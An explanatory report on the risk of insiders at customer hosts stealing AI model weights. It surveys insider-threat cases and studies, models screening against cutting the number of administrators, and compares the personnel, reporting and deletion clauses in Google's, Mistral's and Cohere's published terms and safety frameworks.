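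Coinbase told the US securities regulator that the workers had taken the information from systems they needed for their jobs. Some worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that handles customer service for other firms.

Most of the detail comes from a lawsuit against TaskUs, which Weiss (2025) describes in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*. The complaint alleges that an employee in Indore, India, began stealing data in September 2024 and on some days took as many as 200 photographs of customers' accounts. The hackers allegedly paid $200 per photograph. According to the complaint, the employee and an accomplice also recruited colleagues, and team leaders took part.

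TaskUs fired 226 people in Indore in January 2025. The complaint, citing a former employee, says the company did so because it couldn't work out who was involved. TaskUs disputes this and says it found only two employees who stole data. It told Fortune (2025) that a much broader criminal campaign had recruited the two and had also hit other companies that worked for Coinbase. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025).

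Probably no check at hiring would have caught these workers. None of the accounts mentions earlier convictions or suggests that anyone took the job in order to steal, and the bribes came later. A credit check might flag an applicant with heavy debts, but Fortune links the bribery to low wages, which everyone on the site had in common. If the complaint is right about the prices, 200 photographs would have brought in $40,000 in a day. An employer can't predict from an applicant's past how they will respond to an offer like that two years later.

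Coinbase says its monitoring systems detected workers opening customer records without a business reason, and it repeats this in its *Notice of Data Breach*, the letter it sent to affected customers. The workers had already copied a great deal of data before the systems detected them.

Monitoring might work better for weights because nobody can photograph a 100 GB file off a screen. The thief has to send it over a network or copy it to a drive, and a host can watch or block both. But the host has to stop the transfer before it finishes, because the first complete copy does nearly all the damage. Coinbase, by contrast, lost its data a few customers at a time, so each week of earlier detection would have protected some of them.

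### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, hired one as a principal software engineer. He passed four video interviews, and his background check came back clear because he was using a real American's valid identity, according to KnowBe4's *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. He had also used AI to alter a stock photo for his picture. KnowBe4's monitoring software flagged suspicious activity on his computer, and he became evasive when the security team called to offer help.

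Such workers are still getting jobs. In October 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Prosecutors say two of the defendants, both Americans, helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 US companies. These included healthcare, manufacturing and cybersecurity businesses (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*).

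In September, federal agents had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Some of the homes were "laptop farms", where an accomplice keeps the computers that employers send to new staff. The worker logs in to these computers from abroad, and the connection seems to the employer to come from Texas.

A criminal-record check, even a longer one, is useless against a worker using a stolen identity, because it examines the life of the person whose identity was stolen. The employer needs to establish that the applicant is the person named in the documents. The simplest way is to meet the applicant, compare their face with an original identity document, and hand over the laptop in person. Video calls are weaker. KnowBe4 held four and still hired a worker who was using a stolen identity.

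This risk depends heavily on how the host runs its model. A worker who can never show up in person can't administer an air-gapped system, but an ordinary server that contractors manage remotely is much more exposed. The host may not interview those contractors itself. Prosecutors say a shell company in the United States helped the scheme, so a false worker could arrive through a staffing firm that appears normal.

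### What the insider studies found

These cases made the news because they were unusual or costly. Researchers have also collected larger samples, mostly from police investigations and company files.

CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service did some of the best-known work on insider harm. Their 2005 study of computer sabotage used case files and interviews to examine 49 incidents in critical industries between 1996 and 2002. Most of the saboteurs had technical jobs, and many were system administrators. About 84% were motivated at least partly by revenge. Dismissals triggered nearly half of the incidents, and 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation before the attack. Contractors, consultants and subcontractors made up about a tenth of the sample. The Akhters' case closely resembles those in the study.

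An earlier study by the same two organisations covered 23 incidents in banking and finance, in which 81% of the insiders were after money and fewer than a quarter had technical jobs. CERT's later work on stolen intellectual property describes a different type of offender, typically a scientist, engineer or salesperson who takes material they worked on to a new employer, often around the time they resign. Few of these thieves are system administrators.

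In the sabotage study, 30% of the insiders had been arrested before. In 2012 the criminologist Robert Brame and colleagues estimated from a national survey that police had arrested about the same share of young Americans at least once by the age of 23. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since nearly all the saboteurs were men and they belonged to an older generation, but a check for past arrests may hardly distinguish a future saboteur from anyone else. A conviction for hacking, like the Akhters', would be a much stronger warning than an arrest for a bar fight.

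In 2013, Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government body that advised organisations on security, published a study of more than 120 insider cases from the public and private sectors. In 76% of the cases, the insiders acted on their own initiative after starting work. Only 6% had joined intending to cause harm, and in most of the remaining cases an outsider recruited someone already on the staff.

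CPNI found that the main motive was money in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. The most common kind of act was unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information, at 47%. CPNI also found that organisations had weaknesses including poor pre-employment screening, poor management and too little auditing. But if more than nine in ten insiders form the intention after they are hired, a pre-employment check can catch them only if their past already contained warning signs.

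Permanent employees were responsible for 88% of CPNI's cases, contractors for 7% and agency or temporary staff for 5%. The study does not establish whether contractors are safer than permanent employees, because that depends on their share of the workforce. Contractors would be overrepresented among the cases if they made up 3% of the workforce in these organisations, but underrepresented if they made up 20%.

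Verizon, the American telecoms company, collects far more cases for its yearly report on data breaches. The 2025 edition covers 12,195 confirmed breaches, about 6% of which were cases of people misusing legitimate access. Third parties were involved in 30% of breaches, twice the previous year's share. That figure includes flaws in suppliers' software, so it isn't the share of insiders who work for contractors.

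We can't use any of these sources to estimate the chance that a given administrator will steal weights in a given year, the number a developer would most like to have, because the studies start from known offenders. To calculate a rate, a researcher would also have to count everyone with the same access who did nothing wrong.

The samples also leave out insiders whom nobody caught. A spy who copies a file is more likely to go unnoticed than a saboteur who deletes databases, so CPNI's 6% for deliberate infiltration is probably too low. The figure also dates from before remote hiring became common. Model weights might attract infiltrators more than customer records do, because a foreign government or a rival would need to steal them only once. Still, the findings about motive and timing seem likely to apply, since administrators at a bank that runs Gemini can also be fired, get into debt or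 receive an offer from a criminal.

### Illustration: screening people or reducing their number

Suppose a developer has 50 hosts, each with 12 administrators who could copy the weights, and each of these 600 people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in any one year. These numbers are invented. The chance that nobody steals the weights in a year is 0.9999 to the power of 600, or about 94.2%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 6% a year.

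Suppose that screening keeps out 30% of the people who would have become thieves. That figure is the share of saboteurs who had an earlier arrest, and it is generous because a record check would have to catch every one of them. Each remaining administrator's risk falls to 0.7 in 10,000. Alternatively, suppose the developer does no screening but persuades every host to give access to six people instead of twelve.

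| Measure | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 26% |
| Screening that stops 30% of offenders | 4.1% | 19% |
| Half as many people | 3.0% | 14% |
| Both | 2.1% | 10% |

Halving the number of people with access reduces risk more than this screening does, and screening would have to stop half of all offenders to match it. The true risk per person could be ten times higher or lower, and halving access would still reduce risk more. Reducing access also works against offenders whom record checks miss. It leaves fewer people for criminals to bribe and fewer jobs for a worker with a stolen identity to take, without anyone having to guess who is dangerous.

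In some ways, the calculation overstates the benefit of cutting the number of administrators from twelve to six. A host would naturally remove the people who use their access least, who may also be the least likely to misuse it. A determined criminal who needs only one accomplice could approach the remaining six as easily as the original twelve. With fewer administrators, there are also fewer colleagues to notice something odd.

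Insiders also do not always act independently. The Akhters worked together, and the complaint against TaskUs describes employees recruiting one another. If thieves work in groups, the same number of thieves causes fewer separate incidents, but a group can defeat a rule that two people must approve each access.

### Illustration: how many harmless applicants a record bar excludes

Screening also harms the people it turns away. If 100,000 people applied for administrator jobs, at the same risk of 1 in 10,000, ten of them would steal weights in their first year. In this hypothetical example, a criminal record bars 10% of all applicants and 30% of the future thieves. For comparison, about 8% of American adults had a felony conviction in 2010.

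The bar then excludes 10,000 people, three of whom would have stolen weights that year. That is about 3,300 harmless applicants excluded for each thief. If everyone stayed in the job for five years at the same yearly risk, about 50 applicants would steal weights, and the bar would exclude 15 of them, along with more than 650 harmless people for each thief.

The result depends heavily on how much more common records are among thieves than among other applicants. In this example, they are three times as common. If they were equally common, as the comparison of arrest figures suggests they might be, the bar would work no better than rejecting applicants at random, and would exclude about 10,000 harmless people for each first-year thief.

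A narrower rule turns away fewer harmless people. Suppose an employer rejects only people convicted of computer crime or of stealing from an employer, and that 1 in 1,000 applicants has such a conviction, compared with 1 in 20 future thieves. The employer would reject 100 of every 100,000 applicants, including an average of 0.5 future thieves. That is about 200 harmless people for each thief, a far better ratio than under a broader rule, and it would have kept out the Akhters. But the rule would miss 95% of future thieves, so the host would still need to limit and monitor the access of everyone it hired. The law in many places also restricts how employers may use criminal records, and a narrow rule tied to the job is usually easier to justify.

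## What do the published contracts of Google, Mistral and Cohere require of the host's people?

Google, Mistral and Cohere publish standard terms for customers who run their models outside the developer's own cloud. Such a contract usually includes a main agreement covering payment, confidentiality and liability, additional terms for the product, and an order form recording the price and any other negotiated terms. The order forms are private, so outsiders can compare only the terms each developer offers before negotiation.

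A hospital group might run a model in its own data centre and pay an outsourcing firm to look after the servers. The firm's technician who makes the weekly backup, which includes the model's files, could copy it to a portable drive and take it home. The contracts differ on whether the technician had any right to handle the files, whether the technician had to promise secrecy, and how soon the developer would hear about the theft.

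### Google's Designated Persons

Google's terms for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, last modified on 22 April 2026, contain the most detailed rules about people. The customer must limit access to Google's software and models to a "reasonable number" of employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service. Google calls these people Designated Persons.

An administrator who patches the servers clearly qualifies, but a data scientist who only sends questions to Gemini does not, because that work doesn't require the model's files. Google sets no maximum, and the customer does not have to send Google a list of names or ask for its approval. One hospital could designate five people and another of the same size fifty, and both could argue that their number was reasonable. Still, Google's is the only one of the three developers' contracts meant to limit how many people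 have access, and limiting that number can reduce the risk more than screening does.

Google also requires the customer to let only Designated Persons copy, download, back up or change the models, using access controls, access logs, limits on external storage devices, vulnerability scans, firewalls and intrusion detection. The customer must also limit physical access to the hardware and storage media to Designated Persons, using secured rooms, building surveillance, rules for registering and escorting visitors, and a record of who has custody of the equipment.

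The listed requirements fit the risks fairly well. A limit on external drives might have stopped the technician, and custody records would cover an old disk sent for disposal. The rule on physical access addresses the main weakness of confidential virtual machines. It would also apply to a visiting repair technician, so the host would have to designate that person or keep them away from the hardware. Google mentions escorts, however, so a supervised visit might be enough.

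But most of these measures are aimed at people outside the group. An access log records what a Designated Person copies, but Google does not require anyone to read the log or a second person to approve the copy. If the technician is a Designated Person with permission to make backups, the digital measures may do little except leave a record.

The clause covers only "Google Models", which Google defines as models that it trained and has not released openly, along with versions of them that the customer has fine-tuned. This excludes Gemma, which Google releases openly, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a customer trains on its own data to adjust a larger model. The clause therefore does not require the hospital to protect an adapter trained on patient records, though the hospital has to do so for its own reasons and its patients' sake.

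Google wrote the clause before it offered Gemini on the platform. Google Cloud's terms of 1 February 2024, when the product was called Google Distributed Cloud Hosted, contain it in almost the same words, and Google (2024) kept it in the version of 10 June. The February terms mention translation services, which would be much less attractive to a thief than a frontier model. Google Cloud did not announce until April 2025 that Gemini would come to the platform.

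The requirements for Designated Persons did not become stricter when Gemini arrived. Both 2024 versions had a sentence barring customers from sharing Google's models with any third party. The 2026 version omits it, although the models are still Google's confidential information.

### Gemini as a service that Google operates

Between June 2024 and April 2026, Google added a rule about who may run generative models on the air-gapped platform. The large generative models offered through Google's agent platform, including Google's own, are available there only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets no licence to these models, may use them only through the interface Google provides, and may not download any part of them.

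Google lets customers make a reasonable number of backup copies of its software, but under the contract Gemini is a service, not software, so this permission doesn't seem to cover it. A technician who works for the hospital in the example should therefore not be copying Gemini's files at all, even as part of the weekly backup.

Google does not define "Google-Operated Solution" in these terms. ITPro's *Google is getting serious on cloud sovereignty* quotes a Google executive as saying that Google, the customer or a partner could operate the air-gapped platform. The simplest way to reconcile the terms with this statement is that customers may run the platform themselves, but not with Gemini on it.

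It is harder to tell who counts as the operator when a partner runs the system. If the partner is Google's subcontractor, Google might still count as the operator. Google Public Sector's *Google Cloud Master Agreement*, which is for American public bodies, lets Google subcontract its duties as long as it remains liable to the customer. If private customers' contracts work the same way, Google could choose the operating firm and set rules for its staff. In the example, though, the hospital hired the firm, so it would have to answer for the technician.

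Even when Google operates the model, the hardware is in the hospital's building, and the hospital's guards, electricians and network staff work near it. The hospital still has to keep any of them who are not Designated Persons away from the hardware.

Google can also send people whom the hospital has not chosen. Under Google's support guidelines for the air-gapped version, last modified on 31 July 2025, the customer must arrange access for Google and for "Google-designated individuals" when support requires it, for example for emergency hardware repairs. The guidelines give the customer no right to check these visitors' backgrounds first.

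### Employees, agents and subcontractors

An outsourced technician can be a Designated Person only if Google uses "agents" in the broad sense of people who act on another's behalf. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly, for a person with authority to make legal commitments for someone else. A technician who replaces disks for a hospital does not have that authority.

Another part of the same terms makes this less clear. Google allows the customer to authorise employees, agents and subcontractors to use the software, but the definition of Designated Persons leaves out subcontractors. Google could argue that it left them out on purpose. The hospital could reply that it makes no sense to let subcontractors use software they are not allowed to access. The hospital's reading seems more practical, since so many companies outsource this work, but a careful host would ask Google to confirm it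 in the order form.

The main agreement probably adds a duty of secrecy. Under Google Public Sector's agreement, a customer may share Google's confidential information with employees, agents, subcontractors and professional advisers only if they need to know it and owe a duty of confidentiality at least as protective as the customer's own. If a private hospital signs the same clause, the outsourcing firm must accept that duty in its contract with the hospital, and the technician must owe it too, perhaps through an employment contract.

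This in effect passes the duty of secrecy on to the outsourcing firm. It doesn't oblige the firm to accept Google's list of security measures, but the hospital must make sure somebody carries them out.

The customer must report a breach to Google "promptly and without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. Google sets no deadline in hours. The duty applies when a breach exposes the models to anyone other than a Designated Person, or when someone accidentally or unlawfully destroys, loses or alters them.

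The wording fits theft by an insider poorly. If the technician is a Designated Person and keeps the drive at home, nobody outside the group has had access to the model. The hospital could argue that it has nothing to report until the technician gives the drive to an outsider. A separate clause requires prompt notice of any unauthorised access to Google's software, but Gemini does not count as software. The public-sector agreement has a similar duty for services, which would probably cover the theft if the hospital had signed the same text. Google could make this clear by extending the first clause to misuse by Designated Persons.

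### When a partner resells Google's product

If a partner resells the air-gapped version, "Customer" in Google's terms means the partner, which then has a duty to Google to limit access, secure the room and report breaches. The hospital owns the building and employs or hires the people inside it, but it has no duties to Google under these terms, only those in its contract with the partner.

The air-gapped terms do not tell partners to pass the security duties on to their customers, though Google may require this in its partner agreements. The terms let a partner sublicense the software to a customer that operates the system itself, but that customer may not sublicense it again. The customer must also download the software from Google, unless Google has told the partner how to distribute it. These rules give Google some control over where copies of its software go, but no control over which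 people handle them.

In the example, four contracts now connect Google to the technician: Google's agreement with the partner, the partner's purchase contract with the hospital, the hospital's service contract with the outsourcing firm, and the firm's employment contract with the technician. If any of them omits the duty of secrecy, Google may have no recourse against anyone further down the chain, except under general laws against theft and the misuse of trade secrets.

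Reports of a theft have to go from the hospital to the partner and then to Google. The partner must tell Google promptly after the partner itself learns of the breach, so if the hospital takes three weeks to tell the partner, the partner can still report on time. The breach clause also refers to systems that the "Customer" manages or controls. Because the partner takes the customer's place, a server that only the hospital controls might fall outside part of the clause.

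A partner that also runs the system is better able to keep these promises than one that only sells it, because its own staff are the Designated Persons and it doesn't have to rely on the hospital.

### The connected version

Google's terms for Google Distributed Cloud Edge (the earlier name of the connected version), last modified on 10 August 2023, require the customer to keep third-party administrators off the equipment, except for contractors that the customer or its affiliates engage directly. The outsourcing firm in the example would qualify for this exception, but a subcontractor it brought in for the night shift would not.

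No other contract discussed here excludes subcontractors in this way. A hospital can follow the rule fairly easily, because it only has to check whom it has signed a contract with. But the rule doesn't limit how many employees the direct contractor may assign to the job.

Google wrote these terms for equipment that it owned and maintained. The customer could not change the installed software and had to have a named representative on site during repairs. Storage was also tied to the server, so a stolen or copied disk would be unreadable anywhere else, regardless of what a repair technician had signed.

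Customers now buy and maintain their own servers to run Gemini on the connected version, so the terms for those orders are presumably different. The rule on contractors could easily still apply, but a ban on opening the equipment makes less sense when the customer has to repair it.

The Edge terms also keep in force the personnel section of Google's data-processing addendum, the part of its cloud contracts that covers customers' data. In that section, Google promises to run appropriate background checks on its own staff, as far as local law allows. The section does not require the customer to promise the same for the people who work around the equipment.

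### Mistral's terms for direct customers

Mistral has separate terms for customers who buy directly and those who buy through a cloud provider or reseller. Its models run on standard software, often with readable weights, so their protection depends more on the contract than it would if they ran in a confidential virtual machine.

Mistral AI's (2026) additional terms for direct customers, which took effect on 25 March, contain very little about people. The customer alone is responsible for configuring its infrastructure, and Mistral's advice on how to do so is only a recommendation. The terms do not limit who may handle the weights and have no rule on contractors. They supplement a main agreement, which would normally contain a confidentiality clause, so a technician may owe a duty of secrecy under that agreement.

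Mistral's reporting rule is stricter than Google's. The customer must tell Mistral immediately about any "suspected or actual" unauthorised access to the weights or disclosure of them. It must report when the incident happened, which product was affected, how serious it was, and what the customer has done or plans to do about it. The customer must also take any steps Mistral reasonably requests to limit the damage, and pay for them.

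In the example, the hospital would have to write to Mistral as soon as it suspected that an unexplained transfer to a portable drive included the weights, even if it hadn't yet identified the technician. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), which took effect the previous November, already had the same rule.

An immediate report could help Mistral warn other customers, look for the model online or ask a court to order the technician to return the drive, though it can't undo the loss of the weights. A rule that covers suspicions is therefore useful even if some reports turn out to be false alarms.

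### Mistral's terms for customers who buy through partners

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in effect since 28 May, contain more about secrecy. They apply to customers who get Mistral's products from a cloud provider or reseller, and have special rules for customers with access to the weights. Mistral calls the weights "highly confidential" and requires these customers to protect them at least as strictly as their own confidential information of similar sensitivity.

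An employee like the one who leaked Miqu would have little excuse under these terms if the customer had told them the rules.

Because the standard is relative, its effect depends on the host. A bank may restrict its payment systems to a few administrators, record everything they do and check their backgrounds every few years. It would have trouble justifying weaker protection for Mistral's weights. A small manufacturer whose most sensitive file is a price list could do much less. Mistral sets a minimum, the care a reasonable person would take with information of similar sensitivity, but the two sides might disagree about what that means for a frontier model.

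Mistral's terms let the customer disclose the weights only to directors, employees or consultants, and only as far as the contract's purpose requires. Each recipient must have a written agreement with confidentiality duties at least as strict as those in Mistral's terms. Of the published terms for these products, Mistral's most clearly extend confidentiality duties to the people who receive the weights.

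It isn't clear that the technician is a consultant. Mistral does not define the word, which usually means an adviser rather than someone who runs backups. On a strict reading, the hospital broke the contract when it first let the outsourcing firm handle the weights. If "consultants" includes contractors in general, the hospital needs a written agreement that covers both the firm and the technician. A confidentiality clause in the technician's employment contract might suffice if it is strict enough and covers information belonging to the firm's clients.

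The flow-down requires secrecy but no particular security measures. Mistral AI's contract has no list of such measures like Google's, so the outsourcing firm could promise to keep the weights secret and still let 30 people share an administrator password. Whether the hospital had then broken its own promise would depend on how it protects its other secrets.

Mistral also prohibits vulnerability and penetration testing of its products. The hospital can test the servers and network around the model, but would need permission to test the model's own software for weaknesses that an insider might exploit.

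The hospital accepts these terms as an agreement with Mistral, even if it pays a reseller. It therefore owes Mistral a duty of secrecy and must report a leak to Mistral directly. This avoids the gap in Google's terms, where only the partner has a direct duty to Google.

If someone has gained unauthorised access to the weights, the customer must notify Mistral immediately and give the same details as a direct customer. If a security incident might lead to unauthorised access, the customer must notify Mistral "promptly". An unexplained copy of the backup would probably require only "prompt" notice at first, whereas a direct customer would have to report the suspicion immediately.

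Both sets of Mistral's 2026 terms also incorporate its terms on AI laws. The November 2025 version of those terms adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category in European Union law for the most capable general-purpose models. When Mistral asks, the customer has to cooperate reasonably with security measures that reduce such risks. It also has to report serious incidents within 48 hours, though the ordinary rule still requires it to report a theft of weights immediately.

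### Cohere's Client License Agreement

Cohere's Client License Agreement, last updated on 20 July 2026, applies to customers who get Cohere's models or applications through a partner. These customers make the agreement directly with Cohere, in addition to their contract with the partner.

Cohere allows the customer's employees and contractors to use its products for the customer's internal business. This wording is clearer than Google's or Mistral's that outsourced staff may work with the product. However, the customer may not give any third party access, and the partner provides the technical support. Cohere doesn't explain whether the partner's support engineers count as the customer's contractors or as third parties.

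Cohere makes the customer "solely responsible" for the security of the environment in which the model runs. It lists no security measures and does not ask the customer to limit the number of people with access. Its most specific rule about access is that the customer must keep login details secure, give them only to authorised users and not let people share them. This would help the hospital find out who had used Cohere's software, but the technician may have copied the files through the backup system without logging in to that software.

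Cohere treats its products as confidential information, which the customer may disclose only when the law compels it to. Read literally, this bars the customer from showing them to contractors, but Cohere must intend to allow that because it lets contractors use the products. Cohere doesn't require contractors to sign anything. The technician might have promised the outsourcing firm to keep its clients' information secret, but no specific clause required the hospital to make sure of that.

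The agreement has no rule on backups, but Cohere's documentation lets customers replicate the containers wherever they like, so an ordinary weekly backup is probably acceptable. Taking a backup home is not acceptable, because it is unrelated to the hospital's internal business.

The agreement also does not require the host to report a leak. The hospital could discover the missing backup, have the outsourcing firm dismiss the technician and decide not to tell Cohere. The hospital would have broken its duty to keep the model confidential, but Cohere might never find out.

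Cohere may have less reason than Google to be strict, since the weights of several Command models are already public. This reason doesn't apply to models whose weights Cohere keeps private, but the agreement doesn't distinguish between public and private models.

Cohere adds one rule for North, its platform for AI agents that carry out tasks with a company's data and software. The customer may install North only in an environment that meets minimum requirements, which Cohere provides separately. These could include access rules, but Cohere mentions them alongside technical prerequisites, which suggests they mostly concern hardware and software.

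### How the terms compare

The table compares Google's current air-gapped terms with the other developers' published terms. It leaves out the Edge terms, which Google wrote for an older arrangement. For Mistral's direct customers, it covers only the additional terms, not the main agreement.

| | Google, air-gapped (April 2026) | Mistral, direct customers (March 2026) | Mistral, through a partner (May 2026) | Cohere, through a partner (July 2026) |
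|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have access | A reasonable number of employees or agents who need it to deploy or maintain the service | No rule in the additional terms | Directors, employees or consultants, as far as necessary | Employees and contractors, for internal business |
| Security the host owes | Reasonable measures, with lists of digital and physical ones | Customer configures its own systems; no list of security measures | At least the protection it gives its own similar secrets | Customer is solely responsible; no list beyond rules on login details |
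| Contractors | May use the software; unclear whether they can be Designated Persons | No rule in the additional terms | Unclear unless they are consultants; recipients need a written duty of secrecy | Allowed; no written duty of secrecy required |
| Who owes these duties to the developer | Customer, or the partner if it resells | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| When to report a leak | Promptly and without undue delay | Immediately, even if only suspected | Immediately; promptly for an incident that might lead to a leak | No duty to report |
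| Deleting copies at the end | Required, with no number of days | No rule in the additional terms | Within seven days, with a certificate | Within five days, with a certificate if Cohere asks |
| Background checks | None named | None named in the additional terms | None named | None named |

Google has the broadest deletion rule, since the customer must delete the models from any system it can access. That would include a backup at the outsourcing firm if the hospital could access it. Mistral and Cohere set short deadlines, and a hospital that keeps monthly backups on tape might struggle to find and erase every copy within a week.

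### Screening in the published terms

None of these texts requires the host to check the background of anyone who handles the model. Google's air-gapped terms, Mistral's partner-served terms, Cohere's licence and the public-sector main agreement require no identity checks, references or criminal-record checks on the host's staff. Mistral's additional terms for direct customers don't require them either, though those customers' main agreement could contain more.

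Some clauses could still lead to screening indirectly. Under the partner-served terms, a bank that screens the people who handle its most sensitive data would arguably have to screen those who handle the weights too. Mistral AI can also ask a customer to take reasonable steps to stop recipients of the weights from copying or disclosing them. It might ask for a background check on the technician, but the hospital could refuse an unreasonable request, and local employment law would affect what counted as reasonable.

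Google would have a weaker argument for requiring screening. Its list of required security measures is not exhaustive, so it could claim that screening is a reasonable measure too. But every measure on the list concerns computers, buildings or equipment, and Google could easily have added background checks if it had wanted them. A customer would have good grounds for objecting if Google demanded them later.

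The sanctions rules do require a narrow check. Cohere prohibits customers from making its products available to people on sanctions lists, so a careful host would compare its administrators' names with those lists. Cohere also prohibits use from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. If an outsourcing firm's night shift logged in from one of these countries, the hospital would be in breach, even if the staff were trustworthy. Mistral's partner-served terms and the public-sector Google agreement also require compliance with sanctions and export controls.

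A name check would not detect a worker using a stolen identity or an administrator who has stolen from an earlier employer.

Negotiated contracts may be stricter than any of these texts. In Google Public Sector's agreement, a signed order form takes priority over the general and service-specific terms. If Google's private contracts work the same way, an order form could name the administrators, require checks on them or ban subcontractors. Google lets air-gapped customers ask for operators with a particular citizenship or clearance, and such a request would naturally go into a negotiated document.

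Negotiation can also weaken the terms. A large bank might refuse to let Google define the bank's security measures and insist on its own security policy. That policy could be better than Google's list, or it could leave the choice of administrators entirely to an outsourcing firm.

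## Do safety frameworks and AI laws oblige developers to vet the host's staff?

No published safety framework or AI law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a developer to check the people who run its model on a customer's premises. Some require background checks on people who can access the weights, but these were mostly written with the developer's own staff in mind. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering a host's administrators, but whether it does depends largely on the meaning of "unreleased", which the code does not define.

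### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It defines five security levels by the strongest attackers a system can probably keep away from the weights.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who look for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
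| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, mostly state agencies |
| SL5 | The same organisations' top-priority operations |

SL3 is the first level in this scheme meant to address insiders. An SL2 system might stop a careless employee, but it isn't designed to stop an administrator who uses valid permissions to copy a file. Each level describes only the system that holds the weights, so a developer could reach SL3 in its own data centre while a customer's copy sits on an SL1 server, which a thief would target instead.

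On personnel, RAND mostly advises giving fewer people access to the weights. In a newsletter about the report, RAND lists steps AI companies can take right away, including cutting the number of people authorised to access the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes. The report also advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

On-premises deployment works against both pieces of advice, because every host adds a location and a group of administrators. In the earlier illustration, 50 hosts add 600 people, even if the developer keeps its own list short.

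The levels are advice and bind neither developers nor hosts, and later work extending them hasn't changed that. A second RAND report applies the levels to algorithmic insights, the know-how contained in a developer's code and documents or known to its employees. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level into 43 controls for frontier AI infrastructure, which few hospital server rooms could meet. It has a target date of 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, which take years to prepare.

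### Google's framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and recommends a security level for each.

| What the model can do | Recommended security level |
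|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ |
| Speed up AI development substantially compared with historical rates | 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

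Level 2+, Google's own addition, builds on RAND's SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, and background checks and identity verification for "personnel with sensitive access". Google introduced this level in April 2026, six months before Gemini 3.5 Flash became generally available on customers' air-gapped systems.

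Google's framework doesn't mention copies held by customers. It presents these measures as part of Google's own security infrastructure, although a host's administrator may well have sensitive access in the ordinary sense. The measures are also only examples of what level 2+ "may include". Google follows RAND's security goals, not the detailed measures in RAND's report. It can also accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree.

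Google's reasons for choosing level 2+ also apply poorly to a customer's premises. For weapons-related abilities, it argues that the people whom the model would help most have too few resources to steal it from a well-defended company. That is plausible for weights in Google's data centre, but a night technician at a host can enter the building without spending any money, and even the equipment for a physical attack like TEE.fail is cheap.

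Level 3 may include measures to prevent "unilateral access", so that nobody can reach the weights alone. For a host, this could mean that two people must be present whenever someone opens the server. Google's published contract for the air-gapped version has no such rule.

Google also treats small private releases as less risky than public ones. It may skip its usual capability assessment for a release to a few trusted testers, for example, if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. Google defines these releases as small and restricted to particular outside groups or organisations, which could include a pilot project at one bank. Fewer users will make fewer dangerous requests, but keeping a release small does much less to prevent theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the model.

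### Cohere and Mistral

*The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) sets no RAND security level and no capability thresholds, so a more capable model doesn't automatically trigger stricter security. Cohere considers research on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, too immature to build a policy on, and concentrates on risks it can measure or observe today. It considers a new model ready when tests find no significant decline in safety or performance from earlier versions.

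Cohere lists insider threats among the risks its internal controls address, and it restricts access to unreleased weights especially tightly. Its risk table includes model theft during data preparation and training, but not during deployment or later fine-tuning, when copies may be on customers' servers. For private deployments, Cohere works with customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring.

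Cohere also rates some misuse, such as writing malware, as unlikely in a business because employers control how staff use company systems. Those controls no longer apply to an administrator who has taken a copy of the model home. Cohere's security page, *Industry-leading AI security and data protection*, describes the framework as the first published version and doesn't mention a later one.

Mistral does not appear to have published a comparable framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Google DeepMind and Cohere but not Mistral. Mistral may have a framework that it has shown only to regulators, since EU rules don't always require developers to publish one. Outsiders therefore can't tell which security level Mistral aims for, or whether it has considered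 the copies of its models that customers hold.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Google, Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its security rules apply only to models with systemic risk, so Cohere is committed to them only if it has such a model. The experts who led the drafting of those rules assumed they would cover between 5 and 15 companies.

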